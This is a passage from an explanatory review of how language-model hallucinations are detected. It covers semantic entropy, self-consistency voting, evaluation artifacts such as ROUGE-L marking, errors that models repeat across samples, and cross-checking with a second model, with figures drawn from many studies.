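Some newer methods replace the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, so that a year and a full date can count as nearly the same answer. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, point out that such methods are still sensitive to the choice of similarity measure, the quality of the grouping and fluctuations in the token probabilities. Their method estimates how unstable each answer's probability is and adjusts that probability before calculating the entropy. They report that it detects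 hallucinations better than earlier methods, both in short phrases and in full sentences. The improvement also held when they quantized the models, storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

### Answer length

Answer length affects the score in versions that use token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Without a correction, longer answers contribute more to the entropy even if their tokens are just as probable.

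The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. This assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. Kuhn and colleagues found that the correction made a large difference on CoQA, which has answers of mixed length, and none on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues use the correction but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

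Counting answers avoids this problem, though length can still matter. A longer answer contains more details, and a difference in any one can stop two answers from entailing each other. Two samples that agree on the bridge's opening date may fall into different groups because one also names the architect.

### Questions with several right answers

If a user asks for the name of a French city and ten samples give ten different cities, semantic entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30, even though every answer is right. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that, across uncertainty scores, correct answers to questions with several possible answers were rated more uncertain than correct answers to other questions, which made them harder to tell apart from wrong answers.

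Ambiguous questions can cause the opposite problem. Joren and colleagues give the example of two people called Mia. If a user asks which sport Mia plays, the model may settle on one of them and say "volleyball" every time. In the experiments for *Why Don't You Know?*, models often settled on one reading of an ambiguous question, and the doubt scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Asking some models how confident they were revealed the ambiguity better than sampling did.

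A high uncertainty score therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the answer or the question has several valid answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of uncertainty scores can't tell these cases apart. A classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous added information that the scores lacked. A developer could use such a classifier to decide whether to ask the user for clarification or warn that the answer may be wrong.

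### How word overlap inflated the results

To measure a detector's AUROC, researchers first have to mark each answer as right or wrong. Many studies, including Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 study, automated this with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both it and the reference answer. Studies commonly count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3.

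This rule can fail on simple cases. The *Nature* study includes the question of which European country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The sentence "Fado is the national music of Portugal" shares one of its seven words with the reference, so its precision is 1/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.25. The rule therefore marks a correct answer as wrong. It would also accept the wrong date "1 October 1989" when the reference is "1 October 1998", because two of the three words match.

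*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters by running six detectors on answers from a Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model to questions from three datasets. It marked every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the detectors. Perplexity is based on the token probabilities of a single answer. Semantic entropy and EigenScore both compare repeated samples, but EigenScore compares the model's internal states instead of the text.

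| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered semantic entropy's measured performance somewhat on Mistral and not at all on Llama. It lowered EigenScore's much more. EigenScore scored better than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L but worse on both with the judge, so a developer relying on word overlap would have picked the wrong detector.

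The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity on one dataset with Mistral, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

Answer length seems to be the main cause. ROUGE-L marked nearly every answer over 100 tokens as wrong, regardless of content, so any detector that gave long answers high doubt scores appeared accurate. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, without changing their content, raised the measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

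Length is also a real sign of error, since wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge decided which were wrong. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of the ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helped, but on Mistral it improved on length by only about 0.02.

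The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers compared both marking methods with human labels on 200 answers and got an F1 of 0.83 for the judge and 0.57 for ROUGE-L. They deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often either goes wrong on ordinary answers. The criticism applies less to the *Nature* study because its researchers checked their automatic marking against human judgments.

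*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a later and more pessimistic re-evaluation, compared 22 detectors on twelve open models and six collections of text. In some widely used collections, the right and wrong answers differ so much in wording that a simple comparison of texts separates them almost perfectly. Once the researchers controlled for this, most established detectors performed near chance. The only consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on a model's internal states, one of which was the researchers' own. Neither is an agreement score, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.71–0.77 for semantic entropy in *The Illusion of Progress*. Someone planning to rely on an agreement score should test it on their own questions, with answers marked by people or a capable model.

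### Cheaper substitutes

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. Three approaches reduce the compute needed, but each requires more access to the model than ordinary sampling does.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) predict semantic entropy from a single answer. To train a probe, they record the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at a given token, while it answers a question. They then draw ten samples, calculate their semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe, a linear classifier, learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Once trained, it needs no further samples and can even use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

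Training a probe to predict entropy requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. The probes worked better on new kinds of questions than classifiers trained to predict correctness directly, but they didn't match full sampling. Like sampling, these probes miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because they learn to treat that consistency as a sign of confidence.

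Another approach, from *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), speeds up the sampling itself. Samples often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". With a Llama 2 model, more than 70% of pairs of answers shared an opening, and the shared openings made up more than a quarter of all words. The same preceding text always produces the same next-token probabilities, so the program can store and reuse them instead of recalculating them, which doesn't by itself change the results.

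To speed up sampling further, Gao and colleagues also lower the temperature for tokens that seem to add little to the answer, so that more samples share the same phrasing. This changes the samples, but they report no loss of AUROC. Together, the two techniques made sampling up to three times faster. Even at that speed, ten samples take as long as three or four ordinary answers.

The third approach uses one answer and its token probabilities. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every step. They first collect these values from answers known to be good. For a new answer, they find the share of collected values at or below its average entropy and the share at or below its highest entropy. The doubt score is the square root of the product of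 the two shares. For example, shares of 0.70 and 0.99 give a score of 0.83.

Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples, across ten models, including GPT-4.1, and eight sets of questions. The result is surprising because token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The score also needs a collection of answers marked as good. Without one, the researchers use all the model's answers, which works only if errors are rare.

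## Does disagreement reveal unstable reasoning?

A model has more chances to go wrong on a problem that takes several steps than on a question about a single fact. Developers often have models write out their steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Two samples for the same problem can then follow different steps and reach different answers.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning and chose the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. It raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

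In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The model has to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy answer was 40 because it didn't subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains got the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

### Why a large majority looks like confidence

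Wang and colleagues assumed that correct reasoning chains tend to end in the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. If so, a large majority of chains will rarely agree on a wrong answer. On GSM8K, they found that the share of chains giving the most common answer was closely correlated with accuracy, and they proposed treating a small share as a sign of low confidence. Developers now use this share to decide when to stop sampling or pass a question to a stronger model.

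The method fails when the wrong chains tend to give the same answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its chains. If the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer has four times the support of any other, and a large enough vote will choose it. If all 60% give the same wrong answer, a vote over nine chains is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single chain, and adding more chains lowers accuracy further. The wrong answer would also win with about 60% of the vote, compared with about 40% for the right answer when the errors were spread out, so a threshold on agreement would favour the wrong answer.

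On hard questions, voting across samples often lowers the chance of a right answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. These figures count any drop, including on questions the models almost never got right, and overall accuracy rose slightly for both models. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, where guessing would give 25%.

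### How well agreement predicts correctness

Larger models can have the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.20–0.38 on GPQA and 0.31–0.59 on AIME. The GPQA correlations may be lower because wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only four options.

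The full-size GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most, but its answers were no more accurate than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so selecting for high agreement barely helped. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

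The samples came from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model and the same accuracy. Some of the GPQA questions seem to have ambiguous or wrong reference answers, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

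None of these models is a reasoning model, a newer type trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. It compared agreement across samples with the confidence the model states when asked to rate it from 0 to 100. The table gives average AUROCs.

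| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement is useful here, but it needs about eight long reasoning chains to do slightly better than stated confidence does with one. With only two samples, agreement is at a disadvantage partly because its score has just two possible values. Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either one alone over eight. Which signal worked better also varied by subject. On law questions, agreement did better than stated confidence, which was close to useless.

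In one of the three models, agreement was a weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly. Del and colleagues suggest that during long reasoning the model may already generate and reject alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a cleaner test of what reasoning does. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With eight samples per question, Althoubi estimated how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide:

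collision = Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

The collision rate is the share of pairs of wrong answers to a question that match. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", four of the ten pairs match, so the rate is 0.4. On a set of 500 maths problems, turning reasoning on raised the average rate from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller of two models. The average rose for both models on all five sets of questions. It also rose when the comparison included only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each setting, with and without reasoning. This held in all nine comparisons with enough such questions, so the result doesn't depend on reasoning leaving only the harder questions wrong.

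Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped both kinds of model about equally. On the 500 maths problems, a vote over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, with or without reasoning. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer errors, but disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal those that remain.

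Two other papers are more positive about agreement. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, though it warns that the agreement score is not a probability of being right. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes the link between agreement and accuracy as a main advantage of voting. These findings are compatible with Ding's because accuracy can rise with agreement over a broad set of questions even if high-agreement answers to the hardest questions are often wrong.

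### The answer, the steps and the wording

An agreement score compares the final answers across samples. The reasoning steps can also vary between samples, and the answer can change when someone rewords the question. A model that is stable in one of these ways isn't always stable in the others.

Suppose a jacket costs £100. A shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The right answer is £96, because the cut is 20% of £120, or £24. A model might produce these three chains:

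- The rise and the cut are both 20%, so they cancel out, and the jacket costs £100.
- The price rises to £120. The cut is 20% of the original £100, or £20, so the jacket costs £100.
- The price rises to £120. The cut is 20% of £120, which is £20, so the jacket costs £100.

The first chain ignores the change of base, the second takes the percentage of the wrong price, and the third sets up the right calculation but gets the multiplication wrong. The reasoning is unstable, yet all three answers agree and semantic entropy is zero. If the question were whether the jacket now costs more than £90, the same chains would all lead to the correct answer, "yes".

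Different steps can also be equally sound, as in the two solutions to Henry's bike trip. A detector that flagged any variation in the steps would flag good reasoning too. Someone who needs to trust the steps has to check each one, not just compare final answers.

### Right answers with unsupported steps

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check individual reasoning steps. They collected reasoning chains from ten models on questions that came with all the text needed to answer them. Half the datasets required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other half came from logical reasoning exams. Annotators labelled a step unfaithful if it contradicted the text, contained invented information or made a claim that the text didn't support. Typical errors were attaching a fact to the wrong person or concluding that something must be true when the text said only that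 it might be.

In the test set of 437 chains, 49.5% of those with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. The rate was 47.3% for the exam questions and 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions. Some other chains reached a wrong answer even though every step was faithful.

The researchers chose chains on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary use. This choice probably left out many obvious mistakes, which may lead to wrong answers more often than subtle ones. The "unfaithful" label also covers true facts that the model added from pre-training. Each chain was a single attempt, so the study doesn't measure how often several flawed chains agree.

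A correct final answer is poor evidence that the reasoning steps are sound, and agreement on that answer can't be better evidence. Wang and colleagues found a small example of this in 2022. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the US, PaLM correctly answered "no" in two sampled chains, but one of them supported the answer with inaccurate population figures. That may not matter to a reader who needs only the answer, but if the reader is going to repeat the figures, a grounding check on each step is more useful than sampling another answer.

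### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can't show whether an answer would change with a different prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts for 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They call it prompt multiplicity when different prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

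The two benchmarks gave very different results. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and Med-HALT asks medical questions. The last column below gives the share of questions for which changing the prompt changed the answer at least once.

| Model | Benchmark | Average accuracy | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% |
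| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% |

The two models are about equally accurate on Med-HALT, but Llama 2's answers changed between prompts on nearly twice as many questions. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

To separate persistent errors from ones that come and go, Ganesh and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They counted an answer as persistent if this chance was at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, an answer must appear at least 18 times to qualify. They classed all other answers as random, including those that were right under the standard prompt, because a small change to the prompt could have made them wrong.

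Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were much more often random, especially where the answer was a number, but some persisted. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. Llama 3 8B without instruction training made the same mistake under the standard prompt but changed its answer when the options were reordered.

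The benchmarks aren't entirely comparable, because the researchers changed the prompts in different ways. For TruthfulQA, they reordered six example questions that came before the real question. For Med-HALT, they reordered the answer options, which may affect a model's answers more. Ding also tested reordered answer options, using 48 GPQA questions in their original order and two shuffled ones. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. A model can therefore choose "C" in nearly every sample partly because of C's position in the list.

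Neither kind of reordering changes the wording of the question. Ganesh and colleagues did reword the prompts in a third benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, and found a mixture of persistent and random errors. They used an automatic paraphrasing tool and didn't check that the new versions kept the original meaning.

When a system uses retrieval, rewording a question can also change which documents the search returns. Adding retrieval made more answers consistently right, but it also turned some persistent errors into random ones. Answers were least stable where rewording had most often changed the retrieved documents. Disagreement may therefore come from the search rather than the reasoning. A developer can tell which by rewording the question while keeping the documents fixed.

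### Do detectors find wrong answers or unstable ones?

Ganesh and colleagues also asked whether existing detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. They tested four scores: perplexity, the spread of probability over the options, a comparison of the model's internal representations of the question and the answer, and the probability that the model says "yes" when asked if its answer is correct. They call the last score SelfCheck, but it doesn't draw repeated samples as SelfCheckGPT does.

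For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong ones, then tested whether the difference was consistent across models. They did the same for persistent and random answers. With four detectors and three benchmarks, this gave 12 tests of each kind. The scores differed significantly between persistent and random answers in 11 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated persistent answers from random ones, but none separated right answers from wrong ones.

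Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect consistency, not correctness. That is a little too strong, since half the tests for correctness found a difference. The study also compared averages and didn't calculate AUROCs, so it shows little about how well a detector would rank individual answers. But the pattern makes sense because these detectors, like agreement scores, respond to uncertainty, so they tend to miss systematic errors such as the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

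### When a model grades its own work

Automated systems often have a model write something and then review it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, measured how often the two stages match. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then solves it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes. When the model was prompted to check this output, its answer was that the example lacked at least one of them.

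Mancoridis and Hitzig applied such tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. They compared the results with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed more with their own earlier output tended to reproduce more of the mistakes, even after accounting for medical exam scores. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want a reviewer that shares the writer's standards, but such a reviewer may also approve the writer's mistakes.

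The evidence for a dilemma is limited. Consistency predicted mistakes across models, but when the researchers compared different concepts within the same model, its consistency on a concept no longer predicted its mistakes (p = 0.66). The result therefore rests on a comparison of at most ten models, which differ in many other ways too. The relationship weakened substantially when the researchers removed a single test, on whether a model endorses a right answer with incomplete reasoning. A general tendency to say "yes" could also make a model look consistent, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate the two.

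This kind of consistency differs from agreement across samples because the model's second response is a judgement of its first, not another independent attempt at the question. A model could give ten different prices for the jacket and approve each one when asked to check it, so its judgements would be perfectly consistent with its answers even though no two samples agreed. It could also answer "£100" every time and reject that answer on review, which would reveal an error that sampling had missed. The study gives a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that high agreement across samples makes an answer more likely to be wrong.

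## How often does a model repeat the same wrong answer, and can another model catch it?

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra" in all ten samples. We then ask for the lightest widely used structural metal, and it answers "aluminium" in all ten. The first answer is right, but the second is wrong because magnesium is lighter. An agreement score only compares samples with each other, and for each question all ten have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is therefore 0 in both cases, so any threshold flags both answers or neither. Drawing a thousand samples or using a perfect entailment model wouldn't change this.

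The same applies to partial agreement, such as a seven-to-three split. To tell a right answer from a wrong one with the same score, a detector needs other information, such as token probabilities, a source document or a second model. This limitation matters more when models repeat their errors often.

### Counting repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated wrong answers in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and used an entailment model to test whether all 16 meant the same thing. A wrong greedy answer counted as a "self-consistent", or repeated, error if all 16 did, and as a varying error otherwise. They left out refusals. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers against a key, and a manual check of 300 found one mistake.

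The aluminium answer is one of their examples. They found the same mistake in online blogs and articles, so the model may have learned it from its training data. Another example is a model's answer that the moon is new when the Earth is between it and the sun, which is actually when the moon is full.

The study tested nine models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The counts for TriviaQA are below, with the shares calculated from them.

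| Model | Repeated errors | Varying errors | Repeated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

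Tan and colleagues conclude that as models grow, repeated errors stay level or increase while varying errors fall. This fits the SciQ results well. On TriviaQA, repeated errors rise steeply among the smallest models, perhaps because a weak model rarely gives any answer 16 times in a row. They then fall by 26% between Qwen's 7B and 72B models and by 21% between Llama's 8B and 70B. Varying errors fall by more than half over the same ranges, so repeated errors make up a growing share of the total. An agreement check that accepts unanimous answers would miss at least 29% of the largest Qwen model's errors.

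### Why estimates of the frequency differ

Requiring all sixteen answers to match reduces the number of errors that count as repeated, because a single different sample makes an error count as varying. The low temperature increases that number. If a model choosing between two answers gives the wrong one 90% of the time at temperature 1, fifteen samples will all be wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 99%, and all fifteen will be wrong 83% of the time.

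Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, used a looser rule. They drew three samples per question and kept the questions on which no sample contained the right answer. If at least two of the three wrong answers shared enough words, they called the error a "Ghost". By this rule, 77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors on TriviaQA were repeated. When they required the answers to entail each other, the share fell to 42%. Tan and colleagues' figures for the same model and dataset give 19%. A percentage of repeated errors therefore means little without the number of samples, the temperature and the matching rule.

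The share also depends on the model. Across four models and three datasets, it ranged from 16% to 77% under the word-matching rule and from 7% to 56% under the entailment rule. A Ghost can also be a non-answer rather than a confident falsehood. In one example, a Llama model says three times that it cannot determine a cathedral's religion because several cathedrals share the name. Ganesh and colleagues found far more persistent errors on popular misconceptions than on medical questions, so the type of question matters as well.

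The best available figures for models closer to the frontier come from Ding. The GPT-4.1 results imply that about 70% of that model's wrong majority answers on GPQA had at least 80% agreement. Ding also put 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, which accounts for about three-quarters of all its errors. These are difficult four-option questions, some with doubtful answer keys, so the shares are probably higher than for ordinary factual questions.

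### How badly detectors do on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe here is a small neural network trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's hidden state at the last token.

| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
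| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus one on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The low 0.46 for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition of a repeated error. The researchers selected these errors because all the samples agreed, so a count-based entropy would give nearly every one of them the lowest possible score. No right answer can score lower, and many will tie. If 92% of the right answers were also unanimous, the AUROC would be half of 92%, or 0.46. The opposite selection raises the 0.88, since every varying error has at least one sample that disagrees. The counts of repeated errors are the more important finding.

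The other rows are more informative because their methods don't use agreement. These methods also do worse on repeated errors, which suggests that the model's probabilities and internal states are much the same for many of these errors as for correct answers.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) selected errors differently, using answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. More than 68% of the confident errors of instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Among confident answers, agreement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Selecting answers by probability also favours agreement, since a very probable answer will usually reappear, but it doesn't require the samples to agree.

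Darshan and colleagues tried harder to avoid the circularity. Their raw agreement score had an AUROC 0.35–0.46 lower for Ghosts than for varying errors, a gap they acknowledge is largely built in. When they kept the same groups but scored the answers by how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, the gap shrank to 0.08–0.29. Because this test still measures variation among the same samples, they also ran a stricter one with 18 samples per question from LLaDA, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on two datasets and nearly vanished on the third.

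The cleanest evidence comes from signals within a single answer, where repeated errors seem harder to detect than varying ones, though some detection is possible. The researchers trained a classifier on how confidence changed as LLaDA, a diffusion model, filled in masked text over many steps. The classifier's AUROC was 0.60–0.79 for Ghosts and about 0.1 higher for varying errors. For Dream, a second diffusion model, the gap was clear on only one of three datasets.

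### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines asking a second model with rewording the question. The number 3691 is prime, but in the paper's example GPT-3.5 keeps saying it isn't, usually claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13. GPT-3.5 gives the right answer when asked whether 3691 has any factors besides itself and one, and so does a second model asked the original question.

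The method works as follows:

1. The first model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a further prompt removes any that change its meaning.
2. The first model answers the rewordings. A second model answers both the original question and the rewordings.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer, taken as a pair, with the original pair. Comparing pairs matters because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"
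4. The share of pairs that don't match gives a doubt score for each set of answers, and the method adds the scores together. A weight on the second model's scores can reflect how far the user trusts it.

On questions about prime numbers, rewording alone raised the AUROC from 0.66 for ordinary resampling to 0.99. But the right answer to every question was "yes", and the wrong answers, which the researchers supplied, were all "no", so a rule that flagged every "no" would have scored 1.0. A set of questions about US senators had the same flaw, with "no" always right and "yes" always wrong.

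The results on two sets of 250 open questions, with answers marked by hand, are more credible.

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording, GPT-3.5 only | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model, Falcon 7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Second model, Guanaco 33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording plus Guanaco 33B | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The second model helped on HotpotQA, but on Natural Questions it did worse than rewording alone, and Falcon did worse than resampling GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that the second model was better than GPT-3.5 at HotpotQA but not at Natural Questions. A second model can also decline to answer. Both models refused many of the senator questions, and in a test made up entirely of wrong answers, the check with Falcon caught only 21%.

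The full method also takes a lot of computation. With ten samples in each set, it needs ten answers from the first model and twenty from the second, plus the rewordings and comparisons. Later methods try to reduce this computation.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, found that existing agreement methods already perform almost as well as a detector trained to make the best use of agreement, so better formulas would improve detection little. They consult a second model only when the first model's agreement score falls in an uncertain range. This saves computation, but if the range covers only intermediate scores, the second model will not check a wrong answer that the first model gives in every sample, and the method will miss the error just as agreement alone would.

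In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the question together with the first model's answer, and the method measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's words. If the second model gives "aluminium" a low probability where "magnesium" would fit, the answer gets a high doubt score, however often the first model repeats it. This takes one pass through the second model and generates no new answers, while sampling methods typically generate three to five full answers. But the score could also be high just because the second model would have worded the answer differently.

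### Using a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues' remedy also takes one pass. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on its hidden state estimates whether the answer is wrong. The method combines this with the probe on the first model:

doubt = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The researchers chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, on separate validation questions, though a fixed value of 0.5 also worked well. Across four models and two datasets, the second probe raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.01–0.08 when they trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.05–0.10 when they trained on one and tested on the other. Results on varying errors also mostly improved.

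The choice of second model made a large difference. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC changed as follows:

| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.871 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.951 |

Larger models helped more, and models from another family helped more than models of similar size from the same family. The gain from a 70-billion-parameter model may only reflect that it can answer more of the questions correctly, in which case a developer who can run it might do better to use it to answer the questions instead. That explanation is less likely for the small gain from Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half the size of the model it checks.

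The method requires access to the second model's internal states, and the combined version also requires access to the first model's. Training the probes takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong. These requirements mean the method can't replace a simple check on a closed model.

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

Tan and colleagues expected a second model to help because they found that different models rarely repeat the same error. They took the questions on which Qwen2.5 7B repeated an error and counted how often each of five other models repeated the same one. The overlap ranged from 5.4% for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA to 28.7% for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ. The TriviaQA comparison used 4,638 errors, fewer than the 6,531 in their count by model size.

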